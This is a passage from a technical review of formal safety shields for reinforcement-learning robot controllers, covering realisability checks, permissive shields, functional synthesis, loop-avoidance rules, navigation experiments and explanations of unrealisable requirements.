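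3. **The shield records the action that the robot executed.** Suppose a robot must never turn left twice in a row. The policy proposes a right turn, and the shield replaces it with a left turn because of an obstacle. If the shield stores the proposal instead of the replacement, it will allow another left turn at the next step. The motors must also carry out the command as given, since rounding 9.4 down to 9 would break a rule that requires more than 9.
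4. **The answer arrives in time.** The proof establishes that a replacement exists but not how long a solver needs to find it. The robot shield of Kim and colleagues, which also calls a solver online, gives it a time limit.
5. **The robot stays safe between time steps.** A robot that moves at 1 metre per second and checks its actions ten times a second travels 10 centimetres between checks. It could clip the corner of a table even though its position is permitted at both checks. The designer has to add a safety margin to the requirements to cover this distance.

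The third condition has a counterpart in training. A learning algorithm often includes a *critic*, which estimates how much reward an action will bring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that when a shield replaces an unsafe proposal, the critic should learn from the executed action and not only from the proposal. Otherwise the critic would attribute the executed action's result to the proposal.

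### One strategy or the whole winning region

The shield described so far uses the whole winning region, which contains every move that keeps the controller safe. Rodríguez and colleagues also describe a simpler shield based on a single winning strategy, which picks one pattern for each case and memory state. This shield accepts a proposal only if it produces that pattern.

Suppose the strategy in the example always keeps y above 9 and, when x is at least 10, also keeps y no greater than x. At the first two steps x is 15, so the strategy's pattern requires an output from 10 to 15. The shield therefore replaces the proposals 6 and 5, although neither breaks a rule. It changes three of the five outputs instead of one.

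A shield that replaces few safe actions is called *permissive*. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a shield built from the winning region is at least as permissive as one built from any single strategy. A winning-region shield will not change any sequence of outputs that has already passed through a single-strategy shield.

A single strategy would determine every true-or-false output, which would make the policy pointless. When the outputs are numbers, the strategy still leaves the policy some freedom. For example, when x is 15, the policy can choose any of the six values from 10 to 15.

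A single strategy is faster to compute than the winning region and easier to interpret. It also lets the designer use mature synthesis tools that stop once they find one controller. The theorem for single strategies is not limited to safety properties, as the theorem for winning regions is.

The list of cases also affects how permissive the shield is. If the abstraction omits cases that only give the controller more freedom, such as x ≤ 8 in the example, the verdict stays the same, but the shield treats an input of 0 like an input of 9. If the policy proposes 2 when x is 0, the result is "y ≤ 9 and y > x", which is not on the list for x = 9. The shield therefore replaces 2, perhaps with −1, even though 2 was harmless.

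The most permissive shield thus uses the winning region with all the cases, and the most intrusive one uses a single strategy with as few cases as possible. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that a designer might prefer an intrusive shield for especially critical tasks, so that the specification dominates the policy. However, both shields enforce the same requirements, so the extra interventions make the system safer only if the strategy happens to avoid dangers that the designer did not specify.

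### Choosing the nearest allowed output

Many numbers often produce an allowed pattern, and the solver may return any of them. If a robot proposes a speed of 0.52 and the limit is 0.5, the solver may return 0, which is as correct as 0.5 but much more disruptive.

Rodríguez and colleagues therefore give the solver two kinds of constraints. *Hard constraints* are the requirements, which every solution must meet. *Soft constraints* are preferences, which the solver satisfies if it can. To obtain the output y′ nearest to the proposal y, they add a soft constraint that no other solution is closer:

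∀z ( fₖ(x, z) → |y′ − y| ≤ |z − y| ).

Because the requirements remain hard constraints, a preference cannot make the shield unsafe. A designer can also combine several preferences and weight them in case they conflict. In one example in the paper, the input is 0, the pattern allows outputs from 1 to 9, and the designer prefers outputs above 5. If the shield has to replace a proposal of 4, it returns 6, the nearest value that also satisfies the preference.

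With the winning region, the shield can compare solutions across all allowed patterns. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that a nearest output always exists over the whole numbers, and they say the same holds for other decidable theories. Over the real numbers, however, a nearest output may not exist. If y must be above 9 and the policy proposes 5, 9.1 is allowed, but 9.01 is nearer, and 9.001 is nearer still. The designer can avoid this by requiring y to be at least 9.001, or by accepting any output within a small tolerance of the boundary.

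Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that the action geometrically closest to the proposal may also not be the best alternative for the task. For instance, a robot heading straight for a post might need a slightly smaller correction to pass on the left, even though its destination is on the right.

### The time a correction takes

Rodríguez and colleagues tested their shields on the 13 specifications that Wu and colleagues had used in 2019. The shields took 0.157 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the older method. They also detected violations in less than half the time, even though the new measurement includes the time to choose a replacement pattern.

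The comparison probably exaggerates how much faster the newer method produces outputs. For each specification, the older method's time is the sum, apart from rounding, of two times that Wu and colleagues published in 2019. Each averages less than 0.3 milliseconds. One is for corrections that their shield found by extrapolating from recent values, and the other is for corrections that needed linear programming. When extrapolation succeeds, the shield doesn't need linear programming. If Rodríguez and colleagues reused these measurements, the two methods also ran on different computers.

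The new shields' clearer advantage is what they can do. They handle whole numbers, which the older method's linear programming does not, and doing so did not change the average time. Finding the nearest output increased the average only from 0.157 to 0.171 milliseconds. But all these specifications are small, with at most eight comparisons each.

### Functions computed in advance

Even a fast solver is awkward to run inside a robot. According to *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, 2024), a solver with limited memory and time may not finish, it may return different answers to the same question, and it slows down every reaction.

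Their alternative is to solve the provider's problems once, offline, for all inputs. If the statement ∀x ∃y R(x, y) is true, a *Skolem function* for it is a function h such that R(x, h(x)) is true for every x. For example, h(x) = x + 1 is a Skolem function for the requirement y > x over the whole numbers. *Functional synthesis* means constructing these functions automatically.

The offline phase constructs one function for each case and each pattern that the strategy may choose in that case. The online loop then only has to evaluate the function for the current case and the chosen pattern. In the earlier example, the constant function h(x) = 10 works for the case x ≥ 10 and the pattern "y > 9 and y ≤ x".

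A function can also take the policy's proposal z as a second input and return the nearest allowed output. For the same case and pattern, this is

h(x, z) = min(max(z, 10), x),

which raises z to 10 if it is lower and reduces it to x if it is higher. At x = 10 and z = 11 the function returns 10, as the solver did.

The paper tests this idea on controllers that generate all their own outputs, and leaves its use in shields to future work. Its main example has almost the same rules as the one above, with thresholds of 2 and 1 instead of 10 and 9. The solver took 169 microseconds on average to find an output over 100,000 runs, while the function took 2.9 microseconds. The functions were 50 to 60 times faster than the solver on six other specifications, and constructing them took about two seconds.

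The functions were also more predictable, because a function always returns the same output for the same input. In one test of the solver, 400 steps had more than one correct output. The solver returned the value 2 in 380 of them and 3, 4 or 5 in the other 20, although the same inputs kept repeating. Each output met the requirements, but this variation makes faults harder for an engineer to reproduce. Across the six specifications, between 2% and 15% of the solver's outputs differed from the intended ones.

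However, the provider took only a small part of the total time in the main example. The partitioner took 28 milliseconds to find the right case, about 165 times as long as the solver took to find an output. Replacing the solver with a function therefore shortened the whole step by less than 1%. Rodríguez and colleagues' partitioner checks the cases one by one, and they expect it to be easy to improve. In the earlier example, comparing x with 8 and 10 is enough to find the case.

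Functional synthesis also supports fewer kinds of requirements than the offline check. The tool in these experiments, AEval, accepts only linear arithmetic, so a shield with a rule such as x² + y² ≥ 4 would need a different tool or an online solver.

### Running the shield only where the network may fail

A well-trained policy rarely needs correcting, so most of the shield's checks confirm that an action was already safe. Corsi and colleagues measured this overhead in Particle World, their simple navigation task. The shield changed 5% to 11% of the actions, but checking every action made an episode take 31 to 40 times as much computing time as without a shield. The increase was this large partly because the shield had to check 1,000 formulas, while the small network needed very little time to choose an action.

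Their solution, *verification-guided shielding*, analyses the trained network offline to find the inputs for which it is already safe. The shield then runs only for the remaining inputs. The method has five steps:

1. A program called ε-ProVe divides the input space into boxes and tests random points in each. It classifies a box as probably safe if it finds no unsafe action there.
2. A verifier called Marabou checks every probably safe box. If it finds an input that leads to an unsafe action, it reclassifies the box as unsafe.
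3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes, of which there were about 60,000 per network in Particle World. Otherwise, searching through them online could take longer than running the shield.
4. A solver tries to simplify the description of the unsafe boxes further.
5. In the online loop, the shield runs only if the current input lies in one of the merged boxes.

Merging can enclose some safe inputs along with the unsafe ones. This makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee. The simplification in step 4 made the online check slightly slower, so Corsi and colleagues left it out of their timing tests.

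They tested five networks on each of two tasks. In Mapless Navigation, a simulated robot with seven laser beams crosses an unfamiliar room. The table gives the range of results across the five networks. Computing times are shown as multiples of the time without a shield.

| Task | Steps with shield running | Time with full shield | Time with selective shield | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40× | 13–22× | 41–65% |
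| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8× | 1.5–3.6× | 21–71% |

In Mapless Navigation, the benefit varied widely between networks. The shield ran in less than 4% of steps for three of the five networks, but in more than half for the other two.

The guarantee is stronger for Particle World than for Mapless Navigation. In Particle World, Marabou verified every box that the method treated as safe. Corsi and colleagues skipped this step for Mapless Navigation to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. They also note that an obstacle between two laser beams can go undetected. The robot may then hit the obstacle despite meeting every written requirement.

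With selective shielding, engineers can no longer replace or retrain the network without repeating the offline verification, because a map of safe inputs is valid for only one network. Requirements that depend on the past would add more work, since the shield would have to record actions even when it was not checking them, and the verification would have to cover every possible memory state as well as every input.

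Verifiers can handle only small networks, but many recent robot policies use large models to interpret images and spoken or written instructions. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) therefore divide the policy into two parts. A large model processes the image and the instruction and summarises them in a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, takes this list and readings such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the action.

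ε-ProVe then analyses only the small network, for every possible list of numbers that the large model could send. The large model can misread an image or misunderstand an instruction, but this does not affect the result, as long as the distance readings are correct. The shield runs only for inputs that the analysis has not certified as safe.

The paper also derives a limit on how often the shield has to run. Let μ be the uncertified fraction of the input space, and let D be the highest density with which the robot visits any part of that space. D = 1 means that it visits all parts equally often. The shield runs in at most a fraction Dμ of steps. For example, if 5% of the space is uncertified and D = 3, the shield runs in at most 15% of steps. The limit is weak for a robot that spends most of its time in a few situations, because D is then large.

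In simulations of three tasks, the shielded policies never violated a safety requirement, and the shield replaced few actions. The indoor navigation policy also ran on a physical robot without retraining. Because this method relies on ε-ProVe's random sampling without a second check by a verifier, its safety guarantee is again probabilistic.

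## Requirements with memory, tested on simulated robots (2024 to 2025)

The shield for the robot in the dead end can check all four rules from the current sensor readings and the proposed action. The fourth rule for Kim and colleagues' simulated robot is harder to check. It forbids repeating a recent action in the same position, so the shield has to store the robot's recent actions and positions. Engineers call such a requirement *non-Markovian* because the current state is not enough to check it.

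In their preprint, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) compare the shield for this robot with the alternatives. Hand-written conditions can reject an action but can replace it only with a default. A solver can search for a safe action, but without a realisability check, one may not exist. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues include that check but require finitely many states and actions. The new shield has every desired property in the comparison except answering in real time. The comparison is a little unfair to Alshiekh and colleagues because it classes their shields as unable to handle requirements with memory. Their water-tank shield kept each valve setting for at least three seconds, a requirement that depends on the past.

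The method's new contribution is an automatic realisability check for a robot whose rules involve real numbers, its own motion and its recent past. The published paper presents the method as the first shielding approach designed specifically to ensure safety requirements in continuous state and action spaces. That claim is too broad, because Zhu and colleagues had shielded continuous systems in 2019, and a NeurIPS review of *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) had described that paper's method as shielding for continuous states and actions.

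### The proper shield

Let φ(a, o, h) mean that action a meets all the requirements when the observation is o and the shield state, the shield's record of past steps, is h. Kim and colleagues define a *proper shield* as a function ζ that takes a proposed action, an observation and a shield state, and returns an action such that

φ(ζ(a, o, h), o, h) is true for every a, o and h.

Such a function exists exactly when

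∀o ∀h ∃a φ(a, o, h).

This is the one-step realisability condition with the shield state added.

The offline check treats the action as controlled, and both the observation and the shield state h as uncontrolled. Although the shield writes h itself, h records the past, which the robot cannot change, so at any given step it is as fixed as a laser reading. The only restriction on h is that it must describe a past in which no requirement was broken.

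This condition is stronger than having a winning region. For the braking car, the winning region contained 45 of the 55 states. A shield based on this region works for a car that starts in any of them, because it keeps the car out of the other ten. The shield allows no action in those ten states, so it is not proper for all 55. To make it proper, the designer has to exclude the ten states from the possible observations and show separately that the car never reaches them.

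In return, the online loop becomes simpler. A shield based on a winning region has to look up which moves keep the system inside that region, while a proper shield only has to find an action that meets the requirements now, because there will be an allowed action for any next observation and shield state.

The drawback is that the check may fail because of states that a shielded robot can never reach. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this in the first version of the paper and leave it to future work. The non-blocking shields of *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoid the problem because they need an allowed choice only in situations that their own choices can lead to.

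### Rules about the next state

A collision rule concerns where the robot will be after it acts. A designer who knows how the robot moves can write the rule in terms of the current state and the action instead.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a line. Its position x is greater than 0 and at most 1. At each step it chooses an action a between −1 and 1 and moves to x + a. It must never go below 0, which they write as

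G( 0 < x ≤ 1 → ¬(a < −x) ).

At x = 0.3, for example, the robot must not choose an action below −0.3. The formula uses only the current position and action, so Boolean abstraction can check it.

As written, the formula leaves a small gap. At x = 0.3 it allows a = −0.3, which takes the robot to exactly 0. The condition 0 < x is then false, so the formula no longer restricts the action, and the next action can take the robot below 0. Requiring a > −x would close the gap. A realisability check would not reveal this mistake, because the faulty formula is realisable.

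### A robot that must not return

The second example adds memory. The designer divides the line into intervals, and once the robot has been in an interval, it must stay out of it for the next i steps. For every interval r, this means

G( x ∈ r → x ∉ r at each of the next i steps ).

Suppose there are four intervals, each 0.25 long, and the robot must also stay on the line. At every step, the rule closes the last i intervals the robot has visited, including its current one. The robot can reach any interval in one step because its actions range from −1 to 1.

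- With i = 3, the rule closes at most three intervals, so at least one is always open. The requirement is realisable, and the robot ends up visiting the four intervals in a repeating order.
- With i = 4, the robot has no open interval left after visiting all four. The requirement is unrealisable.

The answer also depends on how far the robot can move. If its actions range only from −0.25 to 0.25, it can reach only neighbouring intervals. The requirement then fails even with i = 2, because the robot eventually reaches an end of the line, where the only neighbouring interval is the one it has just left.

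The check therefore needs a description of the motion. The obvious one is "x equals the previous x plus the previous a", but this compares numbers from different time steps, which takes the requirement outside the logic in which realisability is decidable. Kim and colleagues replace it with a weaker statement for every interval r:

G( x + a ∈ r → X(x ∈ r) ).

If the robot is at 0.3 and chooses a = 0.35, then x + a = 0.65 lies in the third interval, so the next position must also lie there. Each comparison now involves a single time step. The shield has to store only which intervals the robot has visited, which is enough to enforce the rule against returning.

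### The anticipation fragment

The general theorem applies if the current values fully determine the next value of each environment variable that matters to the requirement, and each of these variables has its own equation. The designer can then rewrite the requirement without referring to previous values. Kim and colleagues call the class of such requirements the *anticipation fragment* and conclude that realisability is decidable for it.

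The proof uses substitution. If the next value of v is t(v₁, v₂, …), where t is a computable function of current values, then any comparison P(v) at the next step has the same truth value as P(t(v₁, v₂, …)) at the current step. The designer can therefore make the comparison one step early and carry only its truth value forward. In the example, P(v) is "x is in r" and t is x + a.

The result is a requirement without what Geatti and colleagues call cross-state comparisons, so Boolean abstraction can decide whether it is realisable.

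The method assumes deterministic dynamics, at least for the variables that affect safety. A robot whose wheels sometimes slip does not meet this assumption, because x + a no longer determines its next position. A vehicle also fails to meet it if the designer knows only that its speed changes by at most 30 units per step. The 2025 algorithm of Rodríguez and colleagues accepts a bound like this, but may run forever. The example also relies on finitely many intervals and a fixed number of steps i.

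### What the rewriting can lose

The rewritten description of the motion is weaker than the original, so when the robot aims for 0.65, the environment may put it anywhere in the third interval, such as at 0.74. If the controller can meet the requirement against this stronger environment, it can also meet it against the real one. A "realisable" result therefore holds for the real environment, though an "unrealisable" result may not.

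Suppose the robot on the four intervals can move at most 0.4 per step, and i = 2. The real robot can meet the requirement by cycling through the positions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which lie in three different intervals. From other starting points it can reach a similar cycle.

In the rewritten version, the environment can prevent this. Whenever the robot enters an interval, the environment places it where it can reach only the neighbouring intervals:

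| Interval | Position chosen by the environment | Positions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.05 | up to 0.45 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.3 | up to 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.7 | from 0.3 upwards |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.95 | from 0.55 upwards |

The robot cannot turn back for two steps, so it keeps moving in one direction until it gets stuck at the end of the line. The check then reports a conflict that the real robot does not have.

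Describing the motion more finely can solve this. If the designer uses intervals of length 0.1 for the motion and keeps the longer ones for the rule, the robot can again follow a safe cycle, because the environment has less freedom in where it moves the robot. As with the grids for continuous systems, finer intervals make the check less cautious but require more computation.

No such rewriting can be exact in every case, because even fully known dynamics such as "the next x equals x + 1" are enough to make realisability undecidable. The corollary guarantees an answer only about the rewritten requirement.

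### The navigation task and its collision rules

The main experiment uses the robot with the laser range-finder, which has to reach a target in an unfamiliar rectangular room. Each episode places the robot, the target and several stationary rectangular obstacles at random. The policy receives 30 numbers, including the 23 laser readings, the robot's position and heading, and the location of the target. It outputs a forward or backward movement a₀ and a rotation a₁.

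Kim and colleagues trained the policy for 500 episodes. The reward was 1 for reaching the target, −1 for a collision and −0.01 for every other step. These rewards favor avoiding collisions but also reaching the target quickly.

At each step the simulated robot rotates and then moves in a straight line, so the designers could write separate rules for the two motions. The robot may not turn right if the reading from any beam i is at or below that beam's threshold Tᵢ, and the rule for left turns works the same way.

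The paper's formula is easy to misread. It begins with "there is a beam i such that", followed by "if lᵢ ≤ Tᵢ, then a₁ ≤ 0", where lᵢ is the reading of beam i. If "there is" applies to the whole conditional, one beam with a clear view makes the formula true, even if the robot turns towards an obstacle that another beam has detected. The written explanation makes clear that the condition should apply to every beam.

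The rule for moving forward uses the robot's width W and the forward offset H of the laser sensor. Let θᵢ be the angle of beam i, measured clockwise from the robot's left, so that 90° is straight ahead. After the robot rotates by a₁, the angle becomes θᵢ − a₁. For every beam facing forward, the rule is

lᵢ·|cos(θᵢ − a₁)| ≤ W/2 → a₀ + H < lᵢ·|sin(θᵢ − a₁)|.

The left side is true when the detected point lies in the strip that the robot's body will pass through. In that case, the right side requires the robot to stop before reaching the point. Backward movement has a corresponding rule.

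In one example, the robot is 0.4 metres wide and H = 0.1. A beam pointing straight ahead after the rotation reads 0.5 metres. The point is in the robot's path, so the robot must move less than 0.4 metres. Another beam at 60° also reads 0.5 metres, but its point is 0.5 × cos 60° = 0.25 metres to the side. This is more than half the robot's width, so the point does not limit the movement.

### Sines and cosines in a theory of polynomials

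The decision procedure handles real numbers with addition and multiplication, so it can check polynomials but not sines and cosines. Each beam's angle θᵢ is fixed, so its sine and cosine are constants, which the procedure can handle. But the controller chooses a₁, so cos(θᵢ − a₁) is not a constant. The first version of the paper also includes a two-dimensional rule against revisiting regions, where the robot's next position depends on the sine and cosine of an angle the controller chooses.

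Kim and colleagues do not explain how they fit these terms into the theory. One standard method would work here. Replace the rotation with two controlled variables, c for its cosine and s for its sine, and require c² + s² = 1. Then

cos(θᵢ − a₁) = c·cos θᵢ + s·sin θᵢ,

sin(θᵢ − a₁) = c·sin θᵢ − s·cos θᵢ.

Both expressions are linear in c and s, so splitting the absolute values into cases makes the collision rule polynomial. The limits on the rotation become limits on s if the robot never turns by more than 90° in one step. The constants may need rounding, and the designer must round them in the safe direction.

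The designer could also replace the sine and cosine with polynomial bounds, or restrict the robot to a fixed list of rotations. These methods can give different verdicts, since loose bounds make the rules stricter than necessary and a short list leaves the controller fewer actions. Anyone reproducing the check therefore needs to know which method the designer used.

### A queue of recent actions

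To enforce the rule against repeated actions, the shield keeps a queue of recent steps, each with the robot's pose (position and heading) and action. Real-valued poses and actions rarely repeat exactly, so the designers divided both into grid cells. The shield forbids an action if the queue contains an entry with the same pose cell and action cell.

In the first version of the paper, this is called a liveness requirement, which usually means that something good must eventually happen. The term in the published version, "loop avoidance", is more accurate. Any violation happens at a definite step, so the requirement is a safety property, and meeting it does not guarantee that the robot ever reaches its target.

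The queue also makes realisability difficult, because standing still counts as an action that the robot is not allowed to repeat. Without the queue, a robot that is not touching anything can always stand still.

When the robot has obstacles close on every side, the turning rules forbid any rotation, and the other collision rules allow only a tiny movement forwards or backwards. These movements fall into very few action cells, so a few queue entries can forbid all of them. A realisable version of the rules must therefore exclude such positions from the possible inputs, which the designer specifies before the check, along with the dynamics and the requirements.

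### A test of 500 episodes and the offline check

Kim and colleagues tried three queue lengths and three sizes of action grid. They ran each of the nine combinations for 500 episodes without checking realisability first, and counted the episodes in which the shield found no allowed action.

| Queue length | 3 action cells | 5 action cells | 30 action cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 288 | 6 | 0 |
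| 100 | 336 | 30 | 0 |

A longer queue forbids more actions, and each entry forbids a larger share of them on a coarser grid. With three cells, the robot had no allowed action left in 6% of episodes even when the queue held only one step, and in 67% when it held 100.

Four combinations had no failures. One of them, with a queue length of 100 and 30 action cells, is the version that the offline check found unrealisable.

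If a shield fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of 500 episodes without a failure is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 500 episodes without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%. A robot that makes 200 trips a day could still get stuck more than once a day. The designers would need about 30,000 episodes without a failure, all in conditions like those of real use, to lower the limit to one in 10,000.

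This configuration may fail because the queue can forbid every action. If the grid has 30 action cells in total, a queue of 100 entries can include all of them for the robot's current pose, even in an open room. A queue of 13 entries forbids at most 13 cells and leaves at least 17, although the collision rules may exclude some of those.

It is less clear whether the robot could ever fill the queue this way. To do so, it would have to be in the same pose cell for 30 of the last 100 steps and try a different action each time, although many of those actions would move it out of the cell. A designer could shorten the queue anyway, or try to prove that this case cannot occur and exclude it.

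Kim and colleagues say they used the realisable configuration (30, 13) for the remaining experiments. Their notation puts the queue length first, so this would mean a queue of 30 and a grid of 13 cells. The two numbers are probably reversed, because the nine combinations include a queue of 13 with 30 cells, but no queue of 30 and no grid of 13 cells. The order matters under the counting argument because a queue of 30 can fill a grid of 13 cells.

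### The optimiser and the fallback solver

Once the check has succeeded, the online loop runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield inserts the current observation and the contents of the queue into the rules.
3. If the proposal meets the rules, the robot executes it.
4. If not, an optimiser looks for the allowed action closest to the proposal, within a time limit.
5. If the optimiser does not finish in time, a solver returns any allowed action.
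6. The shield adds the executed action to the queue and, if the queue is full, removes the oldest entry.

The offline check ensures that a safe alternative exists for the solver in step 5 to find. The optimiser affects only how well the robot performs its task, so a timeout there can reduce performance but not safety. The published procedure limits the optimiser's time but not the fallback solver's, and Kim and colleagues list the time needed to compute a safe alternative as an open problem. A simulation can pause until the solver finishes, but a real robot would need a limit on the solver's time or a safe way to wait.

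In the navigation task, the optimiser minimises only the change in rotation. If the policy outputs a safe turn but too much forward movement, all allowed movements with that turn score equally, whether they shorten the forward movement slightly or remove it entirely. Including forward movement in the distance measure would favour the smaller correction.

The published listing of the loop also contains an error. It updates the robot's state before adding an entry to the queue, so it stores the executed action with the pose in which the robot ended up, but the rule needs the pose in which the robot chose the action. An implementation needs to save the old pose first. Using the wrong pose could stop the shield from detecting a loop, but it would not leave the shield without an action, because the check covers every possible queue.

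### Results for the navigation agents

Kim and colleagues tested five agents. Two were fully trained experts, and two "moderate" agents came from an intermediate stage of training. The fifth, the "unsafe" agent, was Expert A without its laser readings, so it could not detect obstacles, but the shield still received those readings.

The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded and the percentage that ended in collision, separated by a slash. Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with 100 runs per seed.

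| Agent | No shield | Collision rules | Collision and loop rules | Both, with optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 87 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 0 |
| Expert B | 88 / 3 | 87 / 0 | 90 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| Moderate A | 77 / 1 | 76 / 0 | 79 / 0 | 80 / 0 |
| Moderate B | 85 / 4 | 85 / 0 | 87 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| Unsafe | 22 / 78 | 40 / 0 | 47 / 1 | 69 / 1 |

The collision rules prevented collisions for all five agents but hardly changed the success rates of the four agents that could see. Runs that would have ended in a collision mostly ended with the robot moving back and forth until time ran out. The loop rules helped some of these robots escape this loop.

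For the four agents with laser readings, the full shield with the optimiser raised the success rate by 2 to 5 percentage points. The standard deviations between seeds were also 2 to 5 points, so the experiment shows fairly clearly that the shield did not reduce performance, but is weaker evidence of an improvement.

The shield had a much larger effect on the unsafe agent, which reached the target in 22% of runs without a shield and 69% with the full one. The optimiser accounted for 22 percentage points of this increase, compared with at most 2 for the other agents. This is probably because the shield often has to override a blind agent, so its choice of replacement action matters more. Even with the full shield, the unsafe agent neither reached the target nor collided in 30% of runs.

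The unshielded experts did worse here than their 98.1% success rate at the end of training would suggest. The fair comparison is therefore between the shielded and unshielded results in the table.

### Constrained training and the particle world

Kim and colleagues also discuss constrained training, which limits the average amount of unsafe behaviour while the policy learns. They conclude that such methods achieve near-optimal safety on average but do not eliminate violations.

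The second test environment was a *particle world*, a simple two-dimensional simulation. Four agents start on different sides and must reach targets on the opposite side while keeping a minimum distance from one another. A collision ends the episode as a failure.

| Model | No shield: success / collision | Shield: success / collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 56 / 44 | 93 / 0 |
| B | 53 / 47 | 95 / 0 |
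| C | 64 / 36 | 96 / 0 |
| D | 66 / 34 | 97 / 0 |

The figures are percentages from the published paper. The preprint gives slightly higher collision rates for three of the unshielded models, which together with the success rates add up to more than 100%.

The increase in success is large partly because the unshielded models had never learned to avoid collisions. The experiment therefore shows that a shield can add a safety rule that training left out, but not how much it would help agents trained to avoid collisions.

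The absence of collisions is more informative. The shield receives every agent's exact position and has a model of how the agents move, so it can apply the distance rule to the actual distances. If the shield enforces the rule, the agents cannot collide.

### Obstacles between the laser beams

The navigation robot observes only part of its surroundings. With the loop rules in place, the unsafe agent still collided in about 1% of runs, even though the shield had an allowed action at every step. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to partial observability and say more laser beams would prevent them.

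The corner of an obstacle can lie undetected between two beams, as in the navigation task of Corsi and colleagues. The beams are about 15° apart, which leaves a gap of about 26 centimetres between them at a distance of 1 metre.

The shield kept the robot within the rules as written, which is all the proof guarantees. The designers wanted to prevent physical contact, but the rules are about laser readings and only approximate that goal. A more thorough realisability check or a faster solver would therefore not prevent these collisions.

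The unsafe agent had no recorded collisions under the collision rules alone. The loop rules may have exposed the gap by making the robot move in new ways near obstacles instead of going back and forth in one place. The other four agents could steer away from obstacles themselves, which may be why the gap caused them no recorded collisions. A shield's weaknesses are therefore easier to find with a bad policy, which is a practical reason to include a blind agent in the tests.

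More beams make the gap smaller but do not close it for every obstacle. A table leg 5 centimetres wide can fit between beams 15° apart whenever it is more than about 19 centimetres from the sensor. If the sensor is in the middle of a robot 40 centimetres wide, the leg can touch the robot's side without any beam hitting it. With twice as many beams, at least one will hit the leg once it is within about 38 centimetres, which leaves some room to react. A 2-centimetre pole could still go undetected.

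The designer can assume a minimum obstacle width and calculate from it how many beams the robot needs. Alternatively, the rules can require a wider margin around every detected point, which covers nearby corners. But a wider margin forbids more actions, and in a narrow passage it may forbid all of them, which would make the rules unrealisable. Kim and colleagues report that a major bottleneck in the navigation task was writing safety requirements that were both reasonable and realisable.

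## When the check fails: explaining and repairing the requirements (2025)

If a specification is unrealisable, the engineer gets no shield, but the environment has a winning strategy that a synthesis tool can write out as an automaton. This automaton has to cover everything the controller might do, so it quickly becomes too complex to read. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez and colleagues print one for a specification with only two rules and note that no one is expected to understand it. They propose searching instead for a short sequence of inputs that forces a violation.

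### Searching a fixed number of steps

The search makes k copies of the variables and the requirement, one for each time step, and checks whether the environment can force a violation within those k steps. It treats anything required after step k as met. If the search finds nothing, it starts again with a larger k.

Take the earlier example over the whole numbers: if x is below 2, the next y must be above 1, and if x is at least 2, the current y must be below x. For k = 1 the search has to decide

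∃x₀ ∀y₀ ¬( x₀ ≥ 2 → y₀ < x₀ ).

The first rule has dropped out because it concerns the next y. The formula is false, since the controller can always answer y₀ = x₀ − 1, so the search misses the conflict. For k = 2 the formula is

There are values of x₀ and x₁ for which no values of y₀ and y₁ satisfy all three of these conditions: if x₀ < 2, then y₁ > 1; if x₀ ≥ 2, then y₀ < x₀; and if x₁ ≥ 2, then y₁ < x₁.

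This is true, and the solver returns x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2. After these inputs, y₁ would have to be above 1 and below 2.

A first input of 0 or −50 would work just as well. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest asking the solver for inputs that are close together, because a designer may dismiss a sudden jump as unrealistic.

### Fixed inputs and inputs that react

The inputs 1 and 2 are an *unconditional explanation*, a fixed list that defeats the controller whatever it does. The search for one has the pattern

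∃x₀ … ∃xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀ … ∀yₖ₋₁ ¬(requirement).

An unconditional explanation is a list of inputs fixed before the controller chooses any outputs, so it must make the requirements impossible to meet even for a controller that knows every future input. Some unrealisable requirements therefore have no unconditional explanation. In Pnueli's example, an output must be on exactly when an input will be on at the next step. A controller that knew the list could always comply.

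In a *conditional explanation*, the environment chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs:

∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ … ∃xₖ₋₁ ∀yₖ₋₁ ¬(requirement).

In Pnueli's example, the environment waits for the first output and then does the opposite.

One specification in the paper has explanations of both kinds. Its four rules are again about whole numbers:

- If x is below 5, y must be above 9 three steps later.
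- If x is from 5 to 9, the next y must be above 9 if the current y is negative, and at most 9 otherwise.
- If x is from 10 to 15, y must be below x.
- If x is above 15, y must be above x.

The unconditional explanation takes four steps. The environment plays a number below 5, then any two numbers, then 10, and the last y would have to be above 9 and below 10. The conditional explanation takes only two steps. The environment plays 7, and its next move depends on y. If y is negative, it plays 10, which leads to the same contradiction. Otherwise it plays 18, and the next y would have to be at most 9 and above 18.

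Rodríguez and colleagues leave open whether a short explanation is better than an unconditional one. Here the designer needs both explanations, because deleting the first rule removes the four-step conflict but not the two-step one.

Either kind of explanation proves that the requirement is unrealisable, but a search that finds nothing does not prove that it is realisable. The unconditional search may fail at every k even when the requirement is unrealisable. The conditional search finds a violation within k steps whenever the environment can force one, and for every unrealisable safety requirement there is some k at which it can. If the conditional search finds nothing up to k = 10, the controller can avoid a violation for ten steps, but the environment may still be able to force one at the eleventh.

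The paper's printed algorithms contain errors, so implementations should follow its definitions instead. The unconditional algorithm puts the negation in the wrong place, so it would report a conflict whenever the controller could break a rule by choosing badly. The conditional algorithm returns "unrealisable" when its search finds nothing.

### Two ways to solve the formulas

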